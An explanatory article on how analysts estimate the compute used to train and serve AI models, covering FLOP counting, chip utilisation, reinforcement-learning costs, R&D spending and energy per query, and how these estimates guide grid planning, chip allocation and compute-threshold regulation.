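# Estimating the compute needs of AI systems, and how the estimates guide infrastructure planning and compute governance

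## What compute is and when AI systems use it

Compute is the computing power used to build and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems, together with the hardware that supplies it. Most of that hardware consists of specialised chips, mainly graphics processing units (GPUs), which companies install by the thousand in data centres. Developers use months of chip time to train a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, and the model then uses a little more compute for every reply it generates. Both amounts have grown fast enough to become a matter of public planning. Grid operators have to find the electricity, governments restrict the export of advanced chips, and some laws impose duties for models trained with more than a set amount of compute. These decisions depend on estimates of how much compute AI systems will need or have already used. The estimates are expressed in a few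 standard units and depend on what the chips are doing at each stage of a model's life.

### Units

People in the field use the word "compute" loosely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than a hundred independent experts, applies it to chips and the software and infrastructure that run them, but notes that it can also mean the hardware alone or a measurement of calculations. The most troublesome confusion is between an amount of work and a speed. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers, and a FLOP count gives the total work used to train or run a model. FLOP/s is the number of these steps that a chip or cluster of chips performs each second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. In the same analogy, FLOP/s is the car's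 speed.

Training a recent leading model takes around 10^26 FLOP, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that this would take about 400 million years if everyone on Earth did one calculation every second. Nvidia's H100, the GPU that became the industry's standard for comparison, has a peak speed of roughly 10^15 FLOP/s at the 16-bit precision common in training. In one second, it can do what would take everyone on Earth about a day and a half. At that speed, one H100 would take about 3,200 years to do 10^26 FLOP, and 100,000 of them would take about twelve days.

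Chips do not run at their peak speed in practice, and the share of it that a workload achieves is called its utilisation. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15 to 35% utilisation for pre-training on the H800, a version of the H100 with the same peak speed but slower memory and connections. At those rates, the work that would take twelve days at peak speed takes about five to eleven weeks. The total is 10^26 FLOP in every case, so a developer cannot work out how many chips it needs from a FLOP count alone.

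Fleets mix AI chips from several makers and generations, so analysts convert them to a common unit. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) divides each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of the H100 and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100 by this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Chips with equal ratings can still differ a good deal in the work they are suited to.

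People who plan buildings and grids measure compute by the electrical power it draws. A data centre's IT load is the power its computing equipment draws, excluding cooling and other overheads. *Energy demand from AI*, by the International Energy Agency (IEA), puts cooling at about 7% of a site's electricity in efficient large data centres and over 30% in less efficient company-run ones. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) estimated the IT load of AI in the UK at 1.8 gigawatts (GW) in 2024, which is slightly more than Seattle's peak demand.

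A gigawatt measures the rate of electricity use, just as FLOP/s measures the rate of computation. Total electricity use can be measured in terawatt-hours (TWh), and drawing one gigawatt for a full year uses 8.8 TWh. In *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the IEA puts the electricity use of all the world's data centres, including those unrelated to AI, at 485 TWh in 2025. It projects about 950 TWh for 2030, which it says is slightly more than Japan's total electricity consumption today.

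### What the chips do at each stage

Companies rarely publish how they divide their chip time, but the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, has done so for its Olmo 3 models. These have 7 billion and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned). *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports the chip time and energy used at each stage of their development. Leading companies train far larger models, so the Olmo 3 breakdown is only a rough guide to theirs.

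Development starts with experiments. Researchers train many small or short-lived models to compare data mixtures, training settings and designs, and many of these runs fail or lead nowhere. For Olmo 3, experiments took 6.85 million of 8.34 million GPU-hours, or 82%, not counting synthetic data. They continued after the main run began, and in every post-training stage they used more than 91% of the chip time. Denain and Wu found a similar imbalance in spending at OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, where final training runs accounted for roughly 10 to 23% of spending on compute for research and development (R&D). The load is uneven because chips sit idle between runs, after crashes and while researchers look for bugs. The chips can be anywhere because no user is waiting for the results.

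Developers also use chips to make training material. In synthetic data generation, an existing model writes examples, such as worked solutions to problems, from which the new model will learn. This work runs in large batches and can be done far from users or from the cluster that trains the model. The Olmo team trained on Nvidia H100s in Texas but used about 4.9 million GPU-hours on the Frontier supercomputer's AMD chips to generate its synthetic data. Morrison and colleagues count those hours separately from the rest because the two kinds of chip do different amounts of computing in an hour.

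Pre-training is what most people mean by training a model. The chips pass a huge body of text through the model, which predicts each next token (a unit of text, often part of a word), and after each batch they adjust the parameters to reduce the error. All the chips work on one model and exchange results constantly, so developers usually keep them together in a single cluster. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The power load is heavy throughout and looks steady over days, but it may swing within a second. The IEA describes repeated swings of more than half of rated capacity in AI data centres, and attributes rapid swings to both training and model use. The chips' distance from users hardly matters. DSIT considers a round-trip delay of over 100 milliseconds acceptable for training, so British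 developers can use chips overseas, except where health, defence or other sensitive data have to stay in the country.

Post-training follows pre-training and shapes the model's behaviour and reasoning. Developers train the model on example answers and on pairs of better and worse answers. They also increasingly use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training process rewards successful attempts. *Energy-Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes the cycle in one common method. The chips generate several responses to each prompt, compare the rewards and update the parameters. The updated parameters then go back to the generating software for the next round.

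Generation and training, the two halves of this cycle, use chips very differently. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) describes using 20 machines for generation and 8 machines for training, each with eight GPUs, for its 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Even so, the training machines spent 75% of their time waiting for responses, which averaged more than 10,000 tokens. Morrison and colleagues estimated that a chip drew about 600 watts during generation and 130 to 220 watts during training, and found that generation took 87% of the energy in the post-training specific to that model. Like pre-training, post-training runs for a limited period and can take place far from users, but an estimate that assumed every chip was busy would be badly wrong.

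Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs. Developers use it while building models, both to generate synthetic data and to produce outputs during reinforcement learning. Morrison and colleagues call the latter functionally identical to serving a model at scale. After release, inference serves users who are waiting for the outputs. A single reply uses little energy. Ostrovsky estimates about 0.6 watt-hours for a 100-word prompt to a free chatbot, less than a microwave uses in ten seconds. The load comes from the number of users and is continuous. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, increase it because they take in and produce far more text than chatbots do. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), inference and R&D each took roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025.

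Whether inference must be near users depends on the use. DSIT argues that text and voice applications need data centres in the UK because they are sensitive both to delay and to who controls the data. By its own figures, the argument from delay looks weak for ordinary text. DSIT treats ten tokens per second as a smooth reading pace, and at that rate a round trip of 100 milliseconds delays a reply by the time of one token. Spoken conversation tolerates less delay, and a car avoiding an obstacle tolerates almost none. For government or medical records, the reason to keep inference within the country is legal and does not depend on delay.

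### The decisions and the numbers they need

| Who decides | What they decide | The number they need |
|---|---|---|
| Planner, such as a grid operator or data centre builder | How much capacity to build, and where | Megawatts at a place by a year |
| Allocator, such as an export-control office or a public computing programme | Who gets scarce chips | A quantity and type of chips |
| Regulator of AI models | Which models carry legal duties | FLOP per model, preferably before training ends |

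No single figure for "AI compute" would serve everyone in the table. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 20 million H100s. Probably only about 12 to 16 million of those were running, because installation takes time, and the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's supply.

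A planner can do little with that total. It has no location, and it does not convert into electricity at a fixed rate. OpenAI's disclosed power capacity rose from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, a little under tenfold, while Epoch AI estimates that its computing power rose about 17-fold. On those figures the power behind each H100-equivalent fell from about 1.9 kilowatts to 1.1 as newer chips arrived. (Epoch AI derived the computing power from the electrical capacity and an assumed mix of chips, so the ratio is itself an estimate.)

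Hardware with the same compute rating can differ in usefulness, which makes it harder to decide how to allocate compute. The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which raw 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Two shipments with the same number of H100-equivalents may therefore be worth quite different amounts to a buyer who wants to run agents. Ownership is also a poor guide to who uses the compute. By Epoch AI's count, five large cloud companies held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of what they use.

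A company's total compute use can rise while the compute used to train its newest model falls. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI used less compute for the final training run of GPT-5 than for that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although the company's yearly spending on R&D compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion to about $9 billion. A regulator would have seen opposite trends depending on whether it measured compute by model or by company.

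The rate of growth matters as much as the level, because each of these decisions takes years to take effect. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the record IT power capacity of a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. A data centre takes two to three years to build, and power lines and plants take longer. If the trend holds, the record will rise eightfold during a thirty-month build. Regulators have to plan for faster growth. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four to six. At fivefold growth, the largest training run would pass a legal threshold set at ten times today's record in less than eighteen months. The uncertainty compounds too, since three years of growth would multiply training compute by 64 at the low end of the range and by 216 at the high end.

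Computing power and electricity use also grow at different rates. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, while the IEA found that electricity use in AI-focused data centres rose by 50%. The rates differ partly because newer chips do more work per watt, chips sold late in the year had hardly started running, and the two figures cover somewhat different sets of hardware. A grid operator who assumed that electricity demand grows as fast as computing power would build far too much capacity.

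### Why governments look to compute

Compute governance means governing AI by measuring, allocating or restricting compute. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard argument for it. Datasets, algorithms and trained models are hard to control because anyone with a copy can pass on another at almost no cost. Chips are easier to control because they are physical objects that a seller can withhold, and a cluster of thousands needs a large building and a conspicuous amount of power. Sastry and colleagues argue that governments can use these properties to see who is developing advanced AI, steer resources towards beneficial uses and enforce rules.

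Only a few organisations can afford the training runs that produce the most capable models, so a rule that applies only above a high compute threshold leaves universities and small firms alone, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out. A government that wants to influence who gets chips also has few firms to deal with. Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of the world's AI compute, and Google's and Amazon's for much of the rest, according to Epoch AI. A handful of companies dominate the manufacturing steps behind these chips.

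The remaining attraction of compute is that it can be counted, though not always precisely. Sastry and colleagues describe computing power as easy to measure, report and verify, which is fair for a company with access to its own chips and logs. Outsiders have to work from power capacity, spending and press reports, so their estimates are imprecise. Epoch AI's 90% range for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025 runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Even with full access, someone has to decide what to count. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* found no agreed standard for measuring training compute, and most estimates of it cover only the final pre-training run, leaving out experiments, synthetic data and post-training.

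## Estimating the compute needed to develop a model

The final pre-training run is the easiest part of development to estimate. Its FLOP count depends almost entirely on the model's size and the amount of training text, so a developer can calculate it before the run starts. An outsider who knows how many chips ran and for how long can calculate roughly the same total. Reinforcement learning and the experiments behind a model are much harder to estimate.

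### Counting the arithmetic

A language model consists mostly of large grids of parameters. To process a token, the chips multiply numbers that represent it by the parameters and add up the results. This takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP per token. This computation, called a forward pass, predicts the next token.

Training adds a backward pass, in which the chips work out how to improve the prediction. They go back through the model's layers and do two calculations at each one. One gives the effect of each parameter on the error, which determines how to adjust that parameter. The other gives the effect of the layer's inputs on the error, which the chips need for the layer before it. Each calculation takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so the backward pass costs about 4N and the two passes together cost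 6N. For D training tokens, this gives:

Training FLOP = 6 × N × D

Training a model with 400 billion active parameters (those used to process a given token) on 20 trillion tokens therefore requires 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

The formula, known as 6ND, leaves out some of the arithmetic of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to others in the text. The omitted arithmetic grows with the length of the text. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) compared the formula with a detailed count for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained mostly on passages of about 8,000 tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and the detailed count gives 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. They advise using the detailed count if most of the training passages are longer than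 about 100,000 tokens.

### Counting the chip time

The hardware-based method starts from the chips:

Training FLOP = number of chips × time × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

An H100 has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. At 35% utilisation it does about 1.246 × 10^18 FLOP in an hour, so the 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP in the example would take about 39 million H100-hours. A cluster of 20,000 H100s would need 80 days. An analyst who knew only the cluster size and the length of the run could reverse the calculation and get the same FLOP count if they assumed the right utilisation.

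Utilisation is usually the weakest input. An early guide to both methods, *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models* by Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, recommended assuming 30% for large language models, though they said they were unsure of the best figure. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20 to 60%. Few developers report their utilisation. Epoch AI's *Records* documents a database of 3,731 AI models and lists a utilisation figure for 63 of them.

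The two methods give similar results when a developer has published enough information to use both. For Llama 2 70B, Epoch AI's calculation from Meta's reported chip-hours gives 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP at an assumed utilisation of 40%, while 6ND gives 8.4 × 10^23. Raising the utilisation to about 43.5% would close the gap. According to Erben and colleagues, the results typically differ by no more than a factor of two even when analysts have to guess some of the inputs.

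Analysts disagree about which method to prefer, mainly because they have access to different information. Epoch AI's *Estimation* favours counting operations where possible, since that avoids guessing utilisation. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method to regulators. Developers have utilisation records and may be more willing to share them than details of a model's design and data. A cloud provider can also help check the chip-hours.

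### From FLOP to dollars

Denain and Wu, whose study of R&D spending appeared in March 2026, convert a FLOP count into a cost by working out the chip-hours and multiplying by a rental price:

Cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Denain and Wu assume a price of $1.50 to $3.00. At 35% utilisation, the example run would cost between $58 million and $116 million. That range is too narrow, because utilisation is also uncertain. They account for this with Monte Carlo simulation, drawing each uncertain input at random many times and looking at the spread of the results. They treat the ends of their ranges for price and pre-training utilisation (15 to 35%) as the 10th and 90th percentiles. With these distributions and the same FLOP count, the example run has a median cost of about $125 million, and 80% of the results lie between about $72 million and $216 million.

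Willison (2025) reposted a note saying that, according to Anthropic, its model Sonnet 3.7 had cost a few tens of millions of dollars and was not a 10^26 FLOP model. As a rough check, the formula puts the cost of 10^26 FLOP at about $120 million even at 35% utilisation and the lowest price, so the two claims are consistent.

### Where the methods go wrong

The largest avoidable error is counting all of a sparse model's parameters. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, and the parameters in the others add no compute for that token. Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 1.04 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active, according to Creeta, in *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend*. Using the total instead of the active count in 6ND would overestimate its training compute more than 30-fold. The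 hardware method avoids this error because it does not use a parameter count.

Low-precision arithmetic can instead lead analysts to underestimate compute. Halving the number of bits used to represent each number typically doubles a chip's peak speed. If the example run had used 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation, an analyst who assumed 16-bit would have reported half the true FLOP. Developers do not always state which format they used. The paper on MedBERT, a model trained for a week on a single chip, does not, and Epoch AI says this could change the compute estimate by a factor of four.

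A 6ND count is the same at any precision, so it treats an 8-bit operation as equal to a 32-bit one. This seems mostly harmless for 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic, since Erben and colleagues report only marginal performance differences between models trained with the same FLOP in the two formats. Networks with one-bit parameters are a harder case because they replace most multiplications with simpler operations. Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 could fall to 0.16 for such networks, but they derive that number from energy use, so it is not really a count of operations.

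Failed runs are missing from both methods unless someone adds them. Interruptions within a successful run matter little: chips failed about every three hours while Meta trained Llama 3, and Erben and colleagues put the loss of utilisation at about 1%. Abandoned runs can matter much more. *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), which describes two small Cantonese models, reports 1,697 GPU-hours for the main stage of reinforcement learning, or 2,472 including failed attempts. By contrast, *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports about 53,000 GPU-hours for an Indian-language model and leaves out tests, discarded runs and retries. Erben and colleagues would also leave out abandoned runs, on the grounds that they do not shape the final parameters. Someone who had to supply the chips would need to include them. (Which operations count in law is a separate matter.)

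### Why reinforcement learning breaks the formula

In pre-training, the developer chooses the number of training tokens, D, in advance. In reinforcement learning, the model generates much of its own training text, so the number of tokens depends on how many problems it attempts, how many times it tries each one and how long the attempts are. Generating a token takes about 2N FLOP, and training on it takes another 6N, for a total of 8N. Some methods use about 2N more to compare the token with the output of a reference model. Attempts discarded before training still take about 2N per token.

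The compute needed for reinforcement learning depends heavily on the length of the attempts. Suppose the developer of the 400-billion-parameter model collects 16 million attempts and trains on all of them. If they average 10,000 tokens, reinforcement learning takes about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1% of the pre-training compute. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, an announcement from Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools, describes attempts that can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. If the 16 million attempts averaged 200,000 tokens, they would take about 10^25 FLOP, or 21% of the pre-training compute. The true figure would be higher, because attention takes a lot of compute on texts of that length.

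Low utilisation increases the chip time further. A model generates text one token at a time, and the chips spend much of each step moving data instead of calculating. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 5 to 20% for reinforcement learning in their main text and 1 to 10% in their appendix, which suggests how uncertain the number is. At 10%, the longer attempts in the example would take about 29 million H100-hours, three-quarters as many as pre-training. At 5%, they would take about 58 million, 1.5 times as many as pre-training, despite using only a fifth as much FLOP.

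No fixed correction to 6ND would solve this, because the split between generation and training changes even within one project. In the main stage of reinforcement learning for *CantoneseLLM v2*, generation took 81% of the time for the smaller model and 87% for the larger one. The larger model's attempts averaged about 3,700 tokens, but a few ran to the limit of 16,384 and delayed the rest. In an earlier stage that used much less compute, generation took only 37% of the time for the smaller model and 23% for the larger one.

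### How much of training is now reinforcement learning

Post-training used to take so little compute that estimates could ignore it. Erben and colleagues calculate that one preference-training stage for Tülu 405B, a model built on Llama 3.1 405B, took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute Meta used to train the original model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a massive shift since then, from scaling up pre-training to adding large amounts of reinforcement learning. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, likewise argue that major gains in capability now come from increasing the compute for reinforcement learning.

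The clearest figures come from Cursor. Its *Introducing Composer 1.5* reports that the company scaled up reinforcement learning 20-fold and used more compute for post-training than for pre-training the base model. For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026 and based on Kimi K2.5, Creeta cites a launch graphic in which Cursor's own training accounts for about 85% of total compute, which would be nearly six times the compute used for the base model. The 85% also includes further training other than reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning's share is lower.

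The share of compute used for reinforcement learning varies widely among smaller projects. The main reinforcement learning stage of *CantoneseLLM v2* took five times as many GPU-hours as its continued pre-training, fine-tuning and preference training combined. The released reinforcement learning run for the Indian-language model took 763 GPU-hours, about 1.4% of the recorded total.

Cursor's share is not a reliable guide to OpenAI's or Google's. Cursor started from a model that another company had already pre-trained, and that model has few active parameters for its size, so pre-training it took relatively little compute. Companies that build their own largest models may have a quite different balance, which they generally keep secret. Still, an estimate for a 2026 model can no longer leave out reinforcement learning, which accounts for most of the compute in some models. Whether this weakens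 legal thresholds depends on how the law counts that compute.

### The final run and the rest of R&D

An estimate of the final training run covers only a small part of a developer's spending on R&D compute. Companies rarely publish the total, but the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai had to disclose theirs when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Denain and Wu compared these totals with the estimated cost of the models each company released, and added an earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI.

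| Company | R&D compute spending | Period of spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 2024 | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | October 2024 to September 2025 | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | July 2024 to June 2025 | 12.3% |

The filings give only the total. To estimate the cost of the final runs, Denain and Wu took FLOP counts for pre-training and post-training from Epoch AI's database and converted them with the cost formula. Because companies pay for compute some months before a model comes out, Denain and Wu matched each period of spending to the models released one quarter later. They then ran 50,000 random draws of utilisation, price and any undisclosed FLOP counts. Each draw applied the same price and utilisation assumptions to all models, which is sensible because an error in the assumed price would affect every model in the same direction.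 Treating the errors as independent would have made the results look too precise.

These estimates are sensitive to a few assumptions. MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose training cost Denain and Wu could only place between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, its share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4 to 23.5%, though this is a lower bound because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo. Z.ai's filing counts fees paid to outside compute providers but not the cost of its own hardware, so its true share may be lower than 12.3%.

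The share could also depend on the period chosen. In a separate breakdown, Epoch AI puts Z.ai's R&D compute spending at $183 million in the first half of 2025, which would be most of the $216 million. With spending rising that fast, matching the models to an earlier period would give a much higher share.

These percentages are shares of spending, and the shares of FLOP are probably different. Chips used for experiments sit idle more often, so a dollar spent on experiments tends to buy less arithmetic than a dollar spent on the final run. If experiments ran at 15% utilisation and the final run at 35%, a final run that took 10% of the spending would account for about 21% of the FLOP. A final run with a lot of reinforcement learning would have lower utilisation, which would bring its share of FLOP closer to its share of spending.

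Denain and Wu also looked for signs that companies behind the leaders need fewer experiments because they can learn from what others have found. MiniMax's higher share of spending on final runs fits that idea, but Z.ai's share does not, and three companies are too few to settle the question. Based on the shares in the table, a company that spent $125 million on final runs in a year would spend between $550 million and $1.3 billion on R&D compute.

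### How fast training compute is growing

The training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year, which means it has doubled every 5.2 months. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, puts the total increase since 2020 at about 10,000-fold. Developers have achieved this by using more chips, training for longer and buying better chips. Training costs have risen more slowly, by a factor of 3.5 a year. Cheaper computing would account for roughly this difference, since AI chips have delivered 49% more performance per dollar each year since 2023.

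The latest record falls short of that trend. xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, was still the largest known training run a year later, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP according to Epoch AI. The highest estimate is now about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, which Our World in Data gives for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The record therefore less than doubled in fourteen months, whereas fivefold yearly growth would have multiplied it by about 6.5. Growth may have slowed as developers put more compute into other parts of R&D, or there may have been larger runs that nobody outside the companies has estimated.

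The second explanation is hard to rule out because many compute figures are missing and the recent part of the trend depends largely on outsiders' estimates. About half of the 1,102 models that Epoch AI classes as notable have no compute figure, as Our World in Data points out. The trend excludes these models, many of which are the newest leading ones. When Epoch AI estimates the compute of an undisclosed model, it may have to rely on second-hand reports of the chips and training time, as it did for GPT-4. It labels that estimate "Speculative", which means a 90% range of a factor of 31 in either direction, compared with a factor of three for estimates based on full disclosure.

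Epoch AI sometimes has to estimate a model's training compute from its test scores. It fits a curve of score against training compute for models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that matches the model's scores. This assumes that the developer gets a typical level of performance from each FLOP, which is risky when algorithmic efficiency keeps improving.

According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP of training compute. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, notes that this figure includes post-training. McCandlish also said that people outside the company generally overestimated its training compute. Anthropic believes that it trains more efficiently than its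 competitors, and if so, estimates based on test scores would be too high.

In the same discussion, the commenter Vladimir Nesov revisited an earlier guess of 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Anthropic's Opus 4 models. Nesov had assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter, but now thought 450 billion and 60 were more likely. By 6ND, the new assumptions give about 7 × 10^25 FLOP, less than a quarter of the old figure. The estimate falls so far because the parameter count affects the result twice, directly and through the number of tokens.

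A developer's total spending does little to fill the gap. Epoch AI's Josh You reported in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic paid nearly $10 billion for compute and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Denain and Wu's cost formula gives a median cost of about $260 million for a 10^26 FLOP run, less than 3% of what Anthropic spent that quarter.

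Errors of this size change the estimated level of training compute much more than its estimated long-run growth rate. If the estimates for today's leading models were all three times too high and those for 2020 models were correct, training compute would have grown about 4.2-fold a year over six years instead of fivefold. If today's estimates were 31 times too high, growth would still have been about 2.8-fold a year. But the estimate for any one new model would be off by the full factor of three or 31.

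## Estimating the compute needed to run models for users

Unlike a training run, which ends, a released model uses compute for as long as people use it. The arithmetic operations per token are easy to count, but it is much harder to forecast the number of tokens and work out how many chips are needed to produce them fast enough for waiting users.

### From users to chips

When a model serves a user, the chips do only the forward pass, which takes about 2N FLOP per token for a model with N active parameters. This applies both to the tokens the model takes in and to those it writes. An estimate of daily compute therefore starts with the users:

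FLOP per day = users × tasks per user per day × tokens per task × 2 × N

Dividing by the work one chip does in a day gives the number of chips:

Chips = FLOP per day ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 86,400)

Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model from the training example has 100 million daily users. Each gives it five tasks a day, and each task uses 2,000 tokens of input and output combined. The model then processes one trillion tokens a day, which takes 8 × 10^23 FLOP. The service would need about 9,400 H100s running at peak speed, or about 94,000 at 10% utilisation.

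The number of chips in the example depends heavily on the guess of 2,000 tokens per task. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) cites data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models. The average request there has about 6,000 tokens of input and 800 of output, which would require 3.4 times as many chips. Coding agents average about 25,000 tokens of input per request. With 1,000 tokens of output, they would require 13 times as many chips as in the example.

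### Why serving takes more chips than the arithmetic suggests

A model generates one token at a time, and for each token the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory. A model with 400 billion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up 200 gigabytes. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips can read 576 terabytes a second, so it can read all the parameters in about 0.35 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token takes about 0.001 milliseconds. If the rack served a single user, its arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time.

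Operators avoid this waste by batching, or serving many users at once, so that one pass through the parameters produces a token for every user in the batch. On the figures above, the rack would need about 310 users before the arithmetic took as long as reading the parameters. Each user also adds to the memory traffic, because the chips store intermediate results for every token in that user's conversation in a KV cache, which they read again for each new token.

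Processing a model's input is easier than generating its reply because all of the input is available at the start. The chips can process thousands of input tokens together, so their speed is limited mainly by arithmetic and barely by memory. Operators take advantage of this difference by processing one user's input while generating another user's reply. They can also use a small, fast model to predict the next few tokens, which the main model checks in a single pass. Epoch AI estimates that this second technique raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2.

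Long inputs reduce the gains from batching. Epoch AI modelled a GB200 rack running Kimi K2.6. With inputs of 8,000 tokens, the rack's output stops rising at about 870 simultaneous users, and adding more only slows everyone's replies. With inputs of 25,000 tokens, output stops rising at about 130 users. The limit falls because the amount of arithmetic needed for attention grows roughly with the square of the input length.

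Real systems run slower than such models predict. When Epoch AI compared its calculations with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, they fit best with chips running at 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory speed. This correction cut the estimate for one rack from 640,000 to 400,000 output tokens per second. Epoch AI then estimated that all the GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, if they ran only Kimi K2.6, could produce 20 billion output tokens per second with 8,000-token inputs, but only 500 million with 128,000-token inputs.

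At 2N FLOP per token of input or output, those results imply utilisation of about 27% of the chips' peak 4-bit speed for the shorter inputs and about 10% for the longest. Both figures are for chips that are busy all day. Demand follows users' waking hours, so a company that buys enough chips for the busiest hour will have idle ones at night. If traffic in that hour is twice the average, average utilisation for the shorter inputs falls from 27% to about 14%.

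Companies try to spread demand more evenly through the day. *The AI Supply Crunch Is Here*, a 2026 press article, describes how Anthropic changed its terms to deter heavy use at peak hours. Developers can also fill quiet hours with non-urgent work, such as generating synthetic data. A round-the-clock average of 10% is reasonable for the example, though a well-run service with short inputs might reach twice that. This average already includes quiet hours, so an analyst who adds a separate allowance for them would count them twice.

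### When serving overtakes training

Pre-training a model with N parameters takes 6N FLOP per token and serving it takes 2N, so total serving compute equals pre-training compute once the model has served three times as many tokens as it was trained on. The model in the example was trained on 20 trillion tokens, so it reaches that point after serving 60 trillion, which takes 60 days at one trillion tokens a day. N cancels out, so an outsider can do the calculation without knowing the model's size.

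Serving overtakes pre-training much sooner when compute is measured in chip-hours. Pre-training took about 39 million H100-hours at 35% utilisation. Serving at 10% utilisation uses about 2.25 million H100-hours a day, so it passes the pre-training total after about 17 days.

Including more of the development work delays the break-even point. Adding reinforcement learning with long attempts, which took about 29 million H100-hours in the earlier example, would move it to 30 days. If the final training run accounted for only a tenth of the developer's spending on R&D compute, as it did at OpenAI in 2024, serving would take roughly 170 days to match the total R&D compute. A popular model passes that point within a year, but a model with a hundredth of the traffic would be replaced by a newer one before reaching it.

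### Energy per query

Published figures for the energy used by a short text exchange range from about 0.24 to 0.6 watt-hours, but they cover different things. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours. That includes the AI chips, the computers that host them, idle backup machines, and cooling and other overheads, but not training, external networks or users' own devices. Google got 0.10 watt-hours when it counted only the active AI chips. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said an average ChatGPT query used 0.34 watt-hours, but he didn't explain what that covered. Ostrovsky's figure of 0.6 watt-hours is an outside estimate.

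Google's figure is also a median, so a minority of very long requests could use most of the energy without affecting the figure. Multiplying the median by the number of prompts would then greatly underestimate the total.

A figure for one service also does not apply to another. If the 94,000 chips in the example drew the same power as OpenAI's fleet, 1.1 to 1.9 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, they would use 5 to 9 watt-hours per task, roughly ten times Ostrovsky's estimate for a free chatbot. The example uses a large model, older chips and fairly long tasks, whereas companies have a strong incentive to run free chatbots on smaller models.

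Short text replies account for a small share of data centres' electricity use. The IEA calculates that if AI text queries replaced all conventional internet searches, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use now. Energy per task has fallen at least tenfold each year, but total use is still rising, partly because people are giving AI systems much larger tasks.

### Reasoning, video and agents

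Video generation, reasoning and agent tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a simple text reply, according to the IEA. Reasoning uses more mainly because the model generates more tokens, writing out its working before it answers. The user may never see most of this working. If a model writes 20,000 tokens of working for a 200-token answer, it generates about 100 times as much text as a model that answers directly. Some systems also make several attempts at a problem and choose the best, which multiplies the total.

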